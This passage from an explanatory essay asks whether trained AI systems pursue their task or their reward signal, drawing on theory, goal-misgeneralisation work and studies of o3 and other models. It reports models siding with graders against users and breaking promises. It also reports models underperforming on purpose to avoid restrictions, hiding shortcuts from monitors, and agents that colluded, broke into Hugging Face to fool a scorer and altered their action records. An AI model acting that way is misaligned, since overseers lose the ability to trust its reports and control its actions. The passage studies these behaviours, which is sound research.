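The direct learner doesn't need a constraint because it uses the same beliefs to predict its rewards and to interpret them. If it knows that the sensor shows 1 whatever the judge sends, it learns nothing from the 1, and its estimate of a loss stays at -1/3. The VRL agent uses separate beliefs for the two tasks, so it can be certain that a jammed sensor will show a 1 and still treat that 1 as evidence about the judge.

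This protection comes from the likelihood, which the designers have to supply (see section 4). Suppose the designers tell the direct learner that its sensor reverses the judge's verdict 10 per cent of the time. After a loss and a reward of 1, its confidence that the judge dislikes losses falls from 2/3 to

(2/3 × 0.1) / (2/3 × 0.1 + 1/3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.18,

and it values the loss at 0.82 - 0.18 = 0.64. If they had told it that the sensor never fails, it would value the loss at 1. In both cases the hidden variable has the same name.

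Renaming the hidden variable would not change the agent's behavior either. Suppose one team of designers calls it "what the judge wants" and another calls it "what the judge's clerk will write down". If their programs are otherwise identical, the two agents will make the same moves in every game. To make the variable represent what the judge wants, the designers would have to write a likelihood on which the clerk can make mistakes, so that the agent sometimes trusts other evidence over the clerk's record.

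Even a good likelihood leaves the pointers problem unsolved, because it describes a judge in the agent's model, and something must connect that judge to the real one. *The Pointers Problem* shows how easily this connection can fail. Suppose an AI system learns what a person wants by asking her to rank pictures of possible worlds. She ranks two worlds about equally because the pictures don't show that a genocide is taking place in one of them, although she would much prefer the other. The system's variable is then correct if it stands for her rankings, but badly wrong if it stands for what she wants.

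The hidden variable may also stand for nothing. De Font-Reaulx imagines Kurt, who tries to maximise holiness. We can explain everything Kurt does even if nothing in the world is holy, and this explanation leaves open whether anything makes his judgements of holiness accurate. A direct learner could be in Kurt's position if the judge had no settled view about, say, games that end when a player falls ill. The learner would keep gathering evidence about a preference that didn't exist, and no result could satisfy its goal in those games.

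*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* offers a way to keep such a variable even if it has no referent. It holds that a person's values are real to the extent that one consistent set of values compactly describes their reward signals. For the direct learner, the intended reward would then be whatever best summarises its rewards. But the rewards from a sensor stuck at 1 are very easily summarised as "everything is worth 1". The account handles human cases such as drug highs by pointing out that people know drugs distort reward. The direct learner would likewise need to know how sensors fail, and that knowledge would have to be part of its likelihood.

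If the variable does refer to something, it is still unclear whether the agent can learn its goal. Petersen points out that learning requires a standard for judging improvement, so anything an agent learns to want seems to serve a goal it already had. For the direct learner, that earlier goal would be "do what the judge intends", and learning would change only its beliefs about what that involves. Petersen accepts that this still counts as learning a goal in an important sense, and compares it to a person who wants to be happy and discovers over time what happiness requires. This view fits the direct learner because it explains how the agent can have a goal and be wrong about it.

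### Is the content only the designer's interpretation?

We might conclude that these agents have no goals beyond the ones people read into them. Petersen leans towards a moderate version of this view, taken from Dennett, on which there may be no fact about exactly what the frog represents. This may not matter, because richer systems leave less room for interpretation. On this view, "either fits" is the full answer for the constrained VRL agent.

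But the designers can only choose between descriptions that fit all of an agent's behaviour. If no photograph has ever fooled an agent, for example, they can call its variable either "the board" or "the picture of the board". Describing the reward maximiser as an agent that wants to win doesn't make it one, because it will rig its sensor whatever they call its variables.

Shea's *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* contrasts accounts like Dennett's, on which a system has a goal if it shows a certain pattern of behaviour, with realist accounts, on which goals are real internal representations that the system uses in its calculations. A realist can therefore find differences between systems that behave identically. Butlin gives an example of such a difference that doesn't depend on representations. Suppose engineers train one network by reinforcement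 and a second to copy the first network's moves. The two behave identically, but only the first learned to make moves because of what they led to. Butlin writes that talk of instrumental value for the second network would be "merely" an "interpretative gloss".

A similar contrast could settle the dispute over the constrained VRL agent. Suppose two programs use the same consistency test, but one ranks the permitted actions by expected observed reward and the other by the expected utility of the resulting states under its present beliefs. Everitt and Hutter's theorem implies that they rank every permitted action identically. But if the test broke, the first would rig its sensor and the second would not. A realist can say that the first program wants reward and the second wants good outcomes, even if the test never breaks and nobody ever sees them behave differently. Everitt and Hutter's agent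 is the first program, since its formula always gives the expected observed reward.

Shea adds that realists should expect an agent to have ways of keeping its representations coherent, so that it doesn't undermine with one action what it is trying to achieve with another. Shea's examples are conflicts between goals, such as wanting to eat everything at a buffet and wanting the respect of one's friends. The VRL agent's conflict is instead between its predictions of reward and its beliefs about what the judge values. The consistency test only avoids this conflict, while the direct learner resolves it by working out what its rewards mean given how it received them. The direct learner can therefore recognise a false success without a rule against producing one.

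## Does training on such an objective produce a policy that has it?

The four chess agents of section 7 maximise their formulas by definition, but a neural network trained on one of these formulas may pursue the formula, something that correlated with it during training, or nothing that deserves to be called a goal.

### From formula to network

Most of the agents that Everitt and colleagues describe in pseudo-code choose a policy in the same way. The agent goes through every possible policy, uses a predictive model to compute the expected total of some quantity under each, and follows the policy with the highest total. The standard reward maximiser and the section 4 agent that judges the future by its current reward function differ mainly in the line that defines this quantity. That quantity is the agent's goal, because nothing else in the program ranks policies.

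Nobody can run such a program on a realistic task. Even with only four possible moves at each of 20 steps, it would have to compare 4²⁰, or about a trillion, sequences of moves. Engineers therefore train a network to do something similar with less computation, but the training objective constrains only what the network does in the situations it encounters in training.

Suppose a network learns chess over a million games in which the equipment never fails. Checkmate, the judge's verdict and the observed reward coincide in every game, so a network that aimed at any one of them would score the same, as would a network with many good habits and no aim. The box and the camera in section 5 raised a similar ambiguity, but a Bayesian agent keeps both hypotheses and can run an experiment to test them. Training produces a single set of weights, which might not represent the alternatives at all.

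Hubinger and colleagues (2019) considered the case where a trained model is an optimiser that chooses plans by an internal standard, which may differ from the training objective. They distinguished outer alignment (see section 1) from inner alignment, which concerns the learned model. Everitt and colleagues write, "In their terminology, our focus is solely on outer alignment." Their proofs about motives therefore apply to a trained policy only if it has acquired the objective in the proof.

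### Reward as reinforcement

Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, which Cohen's interviewers raised in section 5, argues that reward usually won't become a trained network's main goal. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward. The two chess games in section 7, one won without reward and one rewarded without a win, would test for this.

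In Turner's example, a person trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever in the network led to the action, such as a tendency to grab things that look like rubbish. Once the AI learns what the button does, it could press the button itself, but that would only make it more inclined to press again, and its training has given it no reason to want that. If it cares about clearing rubbish, it has a reason not to press the button, since doing so could replace that concern with a concern for the button.

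Turner argues that training selects networks for whatever always accompanies reward just as strongly as for high reward itself. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, the same training selects for reaching red objects. Some theorems guarantee that certain algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest reward, including any reward from tampering. Turner argues that the theorems' conditions don't hold in the real world, where an AI that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself.

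This shows that reward doesn't have to become the goal, but not that it won't. In a note added in 2023, Turner restricts the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO and REINFORCE, which adjust a policy directly without building a model of the world. Turner also expects generally intelligent agents to acquire some weaker desire for reward. He guesses that most people would choose pleasure without pizza over pizza without pleasure.

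A policy that doesn't care about reward may also tamper with it to protect its values. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarks that an AI would probably want to control the button to prevent value changes it wouldn't endorse.

### Policies that respond to reward as they run

Even a model-free method can produce a policy that keeps track of reward. A contributor to the forum discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* illustrates this with two levers, only one of which usually gives a reward. A simple network that takes no input learns to pull the left lever. If someone then stops the training and swaps the levers, the network keeps pulling the left one forever. A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, can take its past rewards as input. After a swap, it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches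 to the other, even though its weights stay fixed.

The contributor describes this as Bayesian inference that the network has learned to do. Suppose that the good lever gives a reward 80 per cent of the time and the bad one 20 per cent, and that the odds of a recent swap start at 1 to 999. If the agent pulls the lever that had been good, it is four times as likely to get no reward if there has been a swap, so each failure multiplies the odds of a swap by 4. Five failures multiply them by 4⁵ = 1,024, to just past even.

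The contributor concludes that reward is this network's optimisation target. But the network might instead be using reward as evidence about which lever is good. Showing which description is right would require rigging the payout, since swapping the levers could not do it. The contributor also notes that the network could be replaced by a one-line rule that repeats the last choice if past rewards add up to more than 5 and otherwise switches. It is hard to see what goal such a rule could have.

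Section 5 covered Cohen's argument that an agent that discovers its task as it goes along must treat some observation as evidence about its goal. In the same interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen doubts that a system could get far more reward than any person could unless it was trying to. He also answers a comparison with evolution, which selected people for reproductive success without making it their aim. He replies that evolution could not prepare people for sperm banks because it selects only on what actually happens, whereas a reinforcement learner with a model of the world can practise on imagined situations in which reward and the things that usually accompany it do not occur together.

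This is a good answer if training includes such situations, but something has to score them. If a learned model of reward supplies the scores, training will push the policy towards whatever that model treats as the source of reward. If the model equates reward with the number the camera records, the policy will learn to pursue that number.

### Planning with a learned value function

Steven Byrnes's essay *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* deals with agents that Turner's restricted argument doesn't cover. These agents plan using a model of the world and a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a situation. They can't look up the true reward for a plan they haven't tried, so they judge it by the value function. Byrnes, who thinks human brains work roughly like this, treats the value function as the agent's desires and compares the learning rule to a simple-minded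 demon that edits them. If the agent values an outcome at 10 and the reward turns out to be -5, the learning rule lowers the value of whatever the agent was thinking about at the time.

Byrnes distinguishes a weak drive to seize reward, where an agent wants more reward if all else is equal, from a strong drive, where it wants only reward. He thinks almost everyone has only the weak drive, and he expects the same problem in AI systems of this kind.

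One reason is that the learning rule in section 1 changes nothing when predictions are correct. Suppose a child has learned that eating sweets brings a reward of 1 and nothing after it. The next sweet produces an error of 1 + 0 - 1 = 0. If she later learns that a signal in her brain also predicts the reward, there is no error left to make her value the signal. Timing may also matter. If credit goes mainly to what comes slightly before an unexpected reward, the reward signal arrives too late to receive much.

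In a later essay, *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes gives the example of people who refuse to try a highly addictive drug. The drug would score highly on their reward function, but the plan to take it scores low on their value function, which determines what they do. Some people with an addiction take a medicine such as naltrexone, which in effect edits their reward function to match their values. An artificial agent that edited its reward function this way would be tampering with its reward to protect its current goals, like the agent in section 4 that walked around the user.

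Further training would bring the value function closer to the reward function, but Byrnes warns that the fit can be too tight as well as too loose. An agent whose desires fit the reward function too loosely may have goals that nobody intended, while one whose desires fit it too tightly will exploit the function's errors, for example by kidnapping people's families to force them to give good feedback. A design that makes tampering worthless removes one such error from the objective, which makes a tight fit less dangerous but does not help with a loose one.

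### Where the objective sits in the program

Whether a system has its training objective as its goal depends partly on what it consults when it acts.

| System | What it consults when it acts | How its goal can differ from the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with a written utility function | The function, applied to a learned model of the world | Variables in the model may not stand for what the designers meant |
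| Actor-critic planner | A learned estimate of future reward | The estimate may be wrong about plans it hasn't tried |
| Policy network alone | No explicit objective | Training may have strengthened habits or aims that only accompanied reward |

The utility agent of section 2 is in the first row. Nobody has to train the goal into it, although the pointers problem of section 7 remains. Many real systems combine approaches from different rows. AlphaGo-style chess and Go programs search through possible moves as they play. Another contributor to *When is reward ever the optimization target* points out that AlphaGo scored positions partly with a learned value function and partly by playing out dozens of imagined games to a win or a loss. A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x risk are wrong* describes such search as maximising reward directly. Learned rules of thumb guide the search, and the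 system improves them by training on the search's results.

A planner with a mistaken goal can become more dangerous as its other parts improve. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a planner with separate models of the world and of reward. A better world model normally helps the planner cope with new situations, but if the reward model is systematically biased, it helps the planner pursue the wrong goal. The paper calls this goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. If the policy is merely incompetent in those situations, the failure is called capability misgeneralisation.

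### The star at the end of the level

The podcast Hear This Idea gives an example from a video game. The player gets reward for reaching a star, and in training the star is always on the right side of the screen. A policy that goes right scores as well in training as one that looks for the star, but it scores worse when the star is on the left.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reported failures of this kind in small trained networks. The experimenters used Procgen, a set of games that generate new levels so that agents have to learn general skills. The agents still pursued the wrong goals when the experimenters slightly modified the games. More varied training reduced the problem by helping the agents distinguish the reward from things that usually accompanied it.

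By that paper's definition, a policy misgeneralises its goal if it gets low reward and its behaviour is better explained by some goal than by none. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition doesn't formally specify what counts as low reward. The definition also relies on behaviour alone, so it can establish that a policy acts like one that seeks the right-hand side of the screen, but not that the network represents the side of the screen, or any goal at all.

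More recent work attributes part of the problem to the use of averages. Suppose the star is on the right in 99 per cent of training levels, and reaching it is worth 1. A policy that always goes right averages 0.99, while one that always finds the star averages 1. Training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible average could produce either policy.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes minimising worst-case expected regret instead, where regret is measured against the best policy for the same level. In the example, always going right has a regret of 1 whenever the star is somewhere else, so training that came within 0.02 of the smallest possible worst-case regret would rule it out. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises expected reward, but not when it approximately minimises worst-case regret. In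 small grid worlds, agents trained on randomly varied levels misgeneralised. Methods that used regret to choose the training levels were more robust, though they didn't always find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret.

This remedy is limited by the quality of the levels and the reward. If the star is on the right in every level the designers can generate, both policies have zero regret. If some level lets the agent rig its reward, a policy that does the task honestly has a large regret there, so the training would teach the agent to rig its reward.

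A policy can therefore differ from its training objective in ways that protect people as well as in ways that harm them. A network trained on a reward it could have seized may end up pursuing the task, because it never learned to seize the reward. But even when only real wins satisfy the objective, a network may learn to pursue positions that look like wins.

### Feedback stored in blocks

Everitt and colleagues wrote that an important next step was to turn their designs into practical algorithms and test them where tampering is possible. *REALab* (2020), an early platform for such tests, puts the feedback inside the agent's simulated world. The feedback passes through registers, each made of two blocks whose distance apart stores a number. The designers write a function that sets this number, but the agent can move the blocks. Moving the offset block corrupts the feedback for the next step,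 while moving the base block corrupts all the feedback after that.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) used this platform to study a version of section 5's decoupled feedback. The agent takes one action, while the supervisor rates another drawn independently from the same policy. Suppose the policy is equally likely to work, which deserves a rating of 1, or to push a block, which deserves 0, and that a push makes the register read 5 whichever action is rated. If ratings applied to the action taken, pushing would receive 5 and working only 1. With independent draws, half the ratings of work are correct 1s and half are corrupted 5s, averaging 3. Pushing averages only 2.5, because its correct ratings are 0s. Training therefore favours work. This result depends on pushes corrupting both kinds of rating equally, and a push that raised only the ratings of pushing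 could still be favoured.

In these experiments, the code specified the feedback function and the learning rule, but the policy was learned. The tests could show whether the policy disturbed the blocks, but not what its goal was. A policy that left them alone might have the task or approval as its goal, or might never have learned what the blocks do. Even a policy that pushed them might only have learned a habit of pushing blocks, as Turner's account would suggest.

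*REALab* suggests that avoiding tampering on its platform is no harder than in the real world, so an agent could pass there and still tamper elsewhere. The simulated physics allows many kinds of tampering, including pushing a block without touching it, but far fewer than real life does. The registers also play a smaller part in the agent's tasks than people play in real tasks, which makes tampering less likely.

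### Building a house from someone else's plan

*AssistanceZero* comes much closer to a direct learner built with deep learning. Its assistant helps a person build a house in a simplified Minecraft. Only the person can see the plan, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. The two share a reward of 1 for each block correctly placed or removed and -1 for each mistake.

The assistant's network proposes actions, estimates future reward, predicts which type of block belongs in each place, and predicts what the person will do next. A search program uses these four outputs to simulate the results of different actions. The network then trains to match the actions the search selected, the rewards that followed, the true plan and the person's actual moves.

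The code therefore specified the form of the reward and the search explicitly. The network learned what houses tend to look like, what a person's actions reveal about her plan, and which actions help. A direct learner also needs a likelihood (see section 4). The designers supplied it indirectly, by training the assistant with a simulated person whose plan the training program knew. The final version of this simulated person combined search with imitation of five people, recorded over 18 sessions.

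The first tests show how much the training method matters when the objective stays the same. A policy trained with PPO on the shared reward built, on average, none of the house. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build little or nothing. Changing the reward to count only the assistant's own actions, and adding another training signal, raised its share to about 7 per cent. According to a footnote in the paper, this change to the reward could be dangerous, because an assistant might stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself. AssistanceZero built 27 per cent of the house, and the simulated person needed 158 actions instead of 200.

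The researchers also switched off the search after training, leaving only the output that proposes actions. This policy built 27.3 per cent of the house, and the simulated person still needed 158 actions. Training with a planner that used explicit predictions of the goal had produced a policy that did equally well without planning. The policy resembles Butlin's network in section 7 that learned by copying another's moves. We can't tell from its score whether it pursues the predicted house or has only acquired habits that tend to produce one.

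With real people, the assistant scored 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. It also learned from corrections, breaking other misplaced blocks after someone broke one or two. This is good evidence that the network uses people's actions to infer the plan.

It is weaker evidence about the network's goal. An assistant whose goal was to build the right house and one whose goal was for people to stop correcting it would both remove the misplaced blocks. To tell them apart, experimenters could give the assistant a way to hide a mistake instead of fixing it. The game gave the assistant no way to hide mistakes and no reward sensor it could reach.

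The researchers suggest training chat assistants in the same way, with one language model simulating the user and another judging whether the assistant has completed the task. An assistant that fooled the simulated user would still get a low score from the judge. But the judge's score would be the observed reward, and a network trained on it could learn to try to convince the judge.

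## Do current language models pursue the task or the reward?

Developers first train large language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, to predict text, and then train them on ordinary reward. For conversation, the reward usually comes from a model that predicts which answers people prefer. For programming and mathematics, it often comes from an automatic grader, such as a program that runs tests on the model's code. None of the models in this section was trained using the designs in sections 2 to 4, so their behaviour shows what ordinary reward training produces but does not test those designs.

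As Section 8 explained, reward training need not produce a policy that pursues reward, but evidence from language models suggests that it sometimes produces something close. In graded programming tasks, some models do what they believe the grader rewards, even when they believe their users or developers want something else. Evidence from other settings is weaker, and no study has found a model that pursues reward in every setting.

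### What a test has to separate

A test for language models has to separate the task from the reward, as the two chess games in section 7 did. Doing the task and scoring well must require different actions, and the model must recognize that they do. If it predicts that the grader will reward good work, it will do good work whether it is pursuing the task or the reward.

In one example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a user asked for an odd number, but data in the prompt showed that the grader rewarded even ones. A version of o3, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers, disregarded the user's request to satisfy the grader. The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, picked this transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

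Even a clear result is consistent with several motives. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, point out that training could equally well produce a model that wants reward, a model with a collection of habits, or a model with an almost arbitrary long-term goal. A model with a long-term goal might score well to keep its developers from modifying it. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* adds that a model might want high reward on the current task as a whole, or want training to reinforce each of its actions. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also make these related motives plausible.

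*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that these motives can matter a great deal later, because models that behave identically in training may behave very differently once people use them. Mallen and Shlegeris use "motivation" to mean whatever favours actions that the AI believes will lead to a certain result, and they make no claim about mechanisms inside the AI. This meaning is closer to Dennett's view of goals in section 7 than to the realist one.

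### Four confounds

A model that has often raised its reward by skipping difficult tests may keep cheating this way out of habit, without representing a grader at all. Højmark and colleagues therefore distinguish reward hacking, a strategy of exploiting flaws in the grading, from reward-seeking, the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

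A model can also follow the grader because it is trying to work out what people want. If it learns that graders prefer double quotation marks, it may reasonably conclude that users prefer them too. On the evidential reading in section 1, the purpose of reward is to support such inferences. But they can be badly wrong. In the LessWrong discussion of *Metagaming matters*, a contributor describes models that use "incredible feats of mental gymnastics" to conclude that the developers wanted an obviously bad action.

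A third problem is that models often recognise tests. In one of the transcripts that Højmark and colleagues collected, a model sided with users because it thought graders would reward that. The test was meant to detect this motive, but the motive led the model to pass. Good results after safety training are hard to interpret for the same reason. OpenAI (2025) taught o3 to reason about a set of rules against scheming, and its rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. OpenAI warned that the model's greater awareness of being tested might have distorted the result, so the drop is not good evidence that the model's goal is about either the task or the signal.

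Finally, a model's written reasoning may not reveal why it acted. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone reading only the reasoning would have thought the model had improved much more than it had.

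### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues try to avoid these problems by changing a model's beliefs and watching what it does. They generate thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, set in a world where the grader has a particular preference. They then train the model to predict the text of these documents, much as it originally learned facts about the world. The documents never describe how AI models behave, because the model might imitate the description. The grader's preference doesn't appear in the prompt, so the prompt looks less like a test.

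An early version of the method failed because a change in behaviour didn't reveal whom the model was trying to please. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional EU law requiring a certain style of code. The model reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

They solved this by setting two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants style A and users want style B, while another copy learns the reverse. The researchers then compute

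A model's tendency to follow the grader over users can be measured as the rate at which it chooses A when the grader wants A and users want B, minus the rate at which it chooses A when the grader wants B and users want A.

The score is positive if the model follows the grader, negative if it follows users, and 0 if it always writes in style A. A model that treats the grader as evidence about users should no longer follow the grader, because it has direct evidence that users want the opposite.

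To check the measure, they trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified all three. For example, the version trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 percentage points. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. One likely reason is that the original model already favoured the grader.

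They then applied the method to four checkpoints of o3, which are copies saved at successive stages of its training. This part of the training targeted capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. The gaps changed much less when the conflict didn't involve the grader. If later checkpoints had simply been better at absorbing documents, all the gaps should have grown. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but results were mixed on the other two.

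### The broken promise

Quotation marks matter little, so the researchers also tested honesty. A model had to promise its supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| What the documents taught the model | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and the leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
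| The grader rewards honesty, and the leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

Swapping the beliefs multiplies the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one.

The 9 per cent is more informative than the 87 per cent, because a model that cared only about finishing its task would also break its promise when the grader rewarded finishing. Such a model wouldn't give up the task nine times out of ten because the grader rewarded honesty. A model that valued honesty for its own sake would keep its promise in both conditions, and one that deferred to the leadership would show the opposite pattern. A test in which the model could falsify regulatory reports produced a similar difference between the early and late checkpoints.

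This is the best evidence so far that reward training can produce a goal about the reward signal. But it comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed more than the model's beliefs about authorities. Højmark and colleagues don't distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

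The experiment also does not show which signal the model pursues. It separates what developers want from what the grader rewards, but it does not separate the inner reward, which the grader sends, from the observed reward, which the model receives. The numbers in the table could come from a model that wanted a favourable verdict from a working grader or from one that would seize the reward channel if it had the chance.

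### Reasoning about graders

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied the written reasoning from the same o3 training run. They call it metagaming when a model reasons about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of its task, like a tabletop game player who uses knowledge from outside the game.

Metagaming became more common during training, on tests of both capabilities and alignment. On the alignment tests, the share of samples in which o3 remarked that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although it hadn't trained on such tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend, because metagaming also increased on tasks where the reasoning stayed about the same length. In one transcript, the model wrote, "But we only care about grade for this conversation."

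These findings alone support neither kind of goal, since a model can think about its grader and still do the task. In one test, the model submitted answers privately, then gave a safety board a copy, which it could falsify. It reasoned more about reward as training went on, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started. Successful reward hacking also stayed very rare during this part of o3's training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya acknowledge that the model's reasoning doesn't directly show why it took the misaligned actions. The essay *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* disputes their reading of the transcripts.

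Later training, which included safety training, reduced metagaming much more on one task than on another. On a task that tempted the model to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9 per cent of samples at the late checkpoint to 2.7 per cent in the released o3, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. The model may have acquired better reasons for behaving well, or it may have kept its old reasons and stopped writing them down. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent.

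In a question-and-answer test, the model sometimes answered badly on purpose after learning that a high score would have an unwelcome consequence, such as blocking its deployment. The rate rose from 1.7 per cent in the late checkpoint to 10.8 per cent in the released o3. This behaviour doesn't fit either goal, because it gives up both the task and the visible score. Unless the model suspected that a hidden grader rewarded low scores, it seems to have been trying to influence what would happen to it afterwards.

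Metagaming is rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01 per cent of sampled conversations between OpenAI staff and Codex, the company's coding tool, and in about 0.03 per cent of sampled ChatGPT replies. This is only weak evidence that the models usually attend to the task, because they may think about graders without writing it down.

Researchers can detect some of this silent reasoning by taking measurements inside the network. Højmark and colleagues report findings that Anthropic published about its own models. In about 5 per cent of a sample of training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of awareness of a grader, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders grew over training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour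 changed and its training reward fell.

The suppression experiment shows that the representation of the grader affects what the model does, which written reasoning alone can't show. This is some evidence that the model's goal is about the reward signal. But a model that used the representation to work out what an unclear task required might also do worse without it.

### Models that learned to cheat

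Another approach is to reward a model for shortcuts and see what else it learns. In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* that models trained on small abuses, such as flattering users, could generalise to editing their own reward. An agent with a goal about the reward signal would do this, but so would one with a general habit of exploiting any opportunity it finds. The study therefore doesn't show which goal, if any, was responsible.

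Anthropic's 2025 study of reward hacking in production training found that models trained on hacking also misbehaved on other kinds of prompts. Højmark and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models had come to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from the task. That could explain misbehaviour on graded tasks, but it less easily explains misbehaviour that nobody rewards. On its own, the result fits a broad change in the models' character at least as well as it fits a goal of seeking approval.

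Such a change doesn't always follow. Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran some of the same tests on o3 and found no misaligned behaviour of this kind, despite its metagaming. In OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a version of GPT-4o trained on examples of reward hacking scored 0 per cent on the main measure of misalignment, as did a comparison model. But an internal feature that the researchers associate with a toxic persona became more active, and a version of o3-mini that had learned to hack sabotaged oversight more often. These results concern how widely bad behaviour spreads, and aren't evidence that a model's goal is either the task or the reward signal.

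A more recent experiment comes closer to separating pursuit of the task from pursuit of the reward. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes Hacker Opus, a version of Claude that Anthropic researchers led by Richard Qi trained in August 2026 on the worst training environments they could find. It cheated readily on benchmarks. On tasks that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But researchers could get it to help with requests like that by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible.

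Hacker Opus therefore seems to misbehave in response to grading rather than because it has become bad in general. This supports the view that it has a goal about the reward signal that operates only in graded settings, but the misbehavior could also be a habit triggered by the presence of a grader. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could make the model believe that this particular grader rewards refusals. If the model had the goal of getting a good grade, it would then refuse, whereas if it had only the habit, it would keep misbehaving.

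Højmark and colleagues ran a similar test on two other models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tasks. They measured how far each model's coding style followed the grader's supposed preference. The training raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the tricks the models had learned, so a habit of using those tricks can't explain the change. This is evidence that the models have a goal about the reward signal, though it is strong for gpt-oss-120b and only weak for Kimi.

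### Agents that studied their scorer

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating on a security benchmark broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI first reported that the agents did this to steal solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) came to a different view in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after six days of work at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra are from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is from Redwood Research.

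Investigators found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Greenblatt's summary of the investigation lists less common motives, including finding solutions to particular tasks and obtaining shared infrastructure.

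Many of the tasks were impossible to complete in the required way, and many agents were already confident that theirs was. These agents had also found a way to produce the expected answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. They didn't need the attack to get the answers, and it couldn't help them do the task as instructed, so the only thing left to gain was a passing score. METR (2026) reports that the agents also recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, so they hadn't simply misread what people wanted.

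The incident therefore supports the view that the agents had a goal about the signal, but it is an incomplete test. Under Turner's definition (section 8), a reward optimiser prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. An agent with an impossible task never faces that choice. Most of the messages in the first hours were about valid solutions, and most of the later ones were about fooling the scorer. Agents that preferred honest success would behave this way, but so would agents that tried the easiest route to a score first.

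Some agents also took part in experiments that put their own scores at risk but showed the others how to cheat. An agent that cared only about its own reward wouldn't do this unless it had little to lose. Some of them did have little to lose, because the agents recruiting for the experiments looked for others that had almost used up their budgets or expected the scorer to disqualify them. Agents also generally tended to help their peers, and one researcher noted that training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases.

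Most of the evidence about motives comes from the agents' written reasoning. The agents worked hard to alter the records of their actions but seemed uninterested in altering their reasoning, which makes it somewhat more believable. However, Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to read the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. These AI readers made errors, and they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the incident were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, so the incident is weaker evidence about the models the public uses. The investigation didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour.

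### Caring about how it looks

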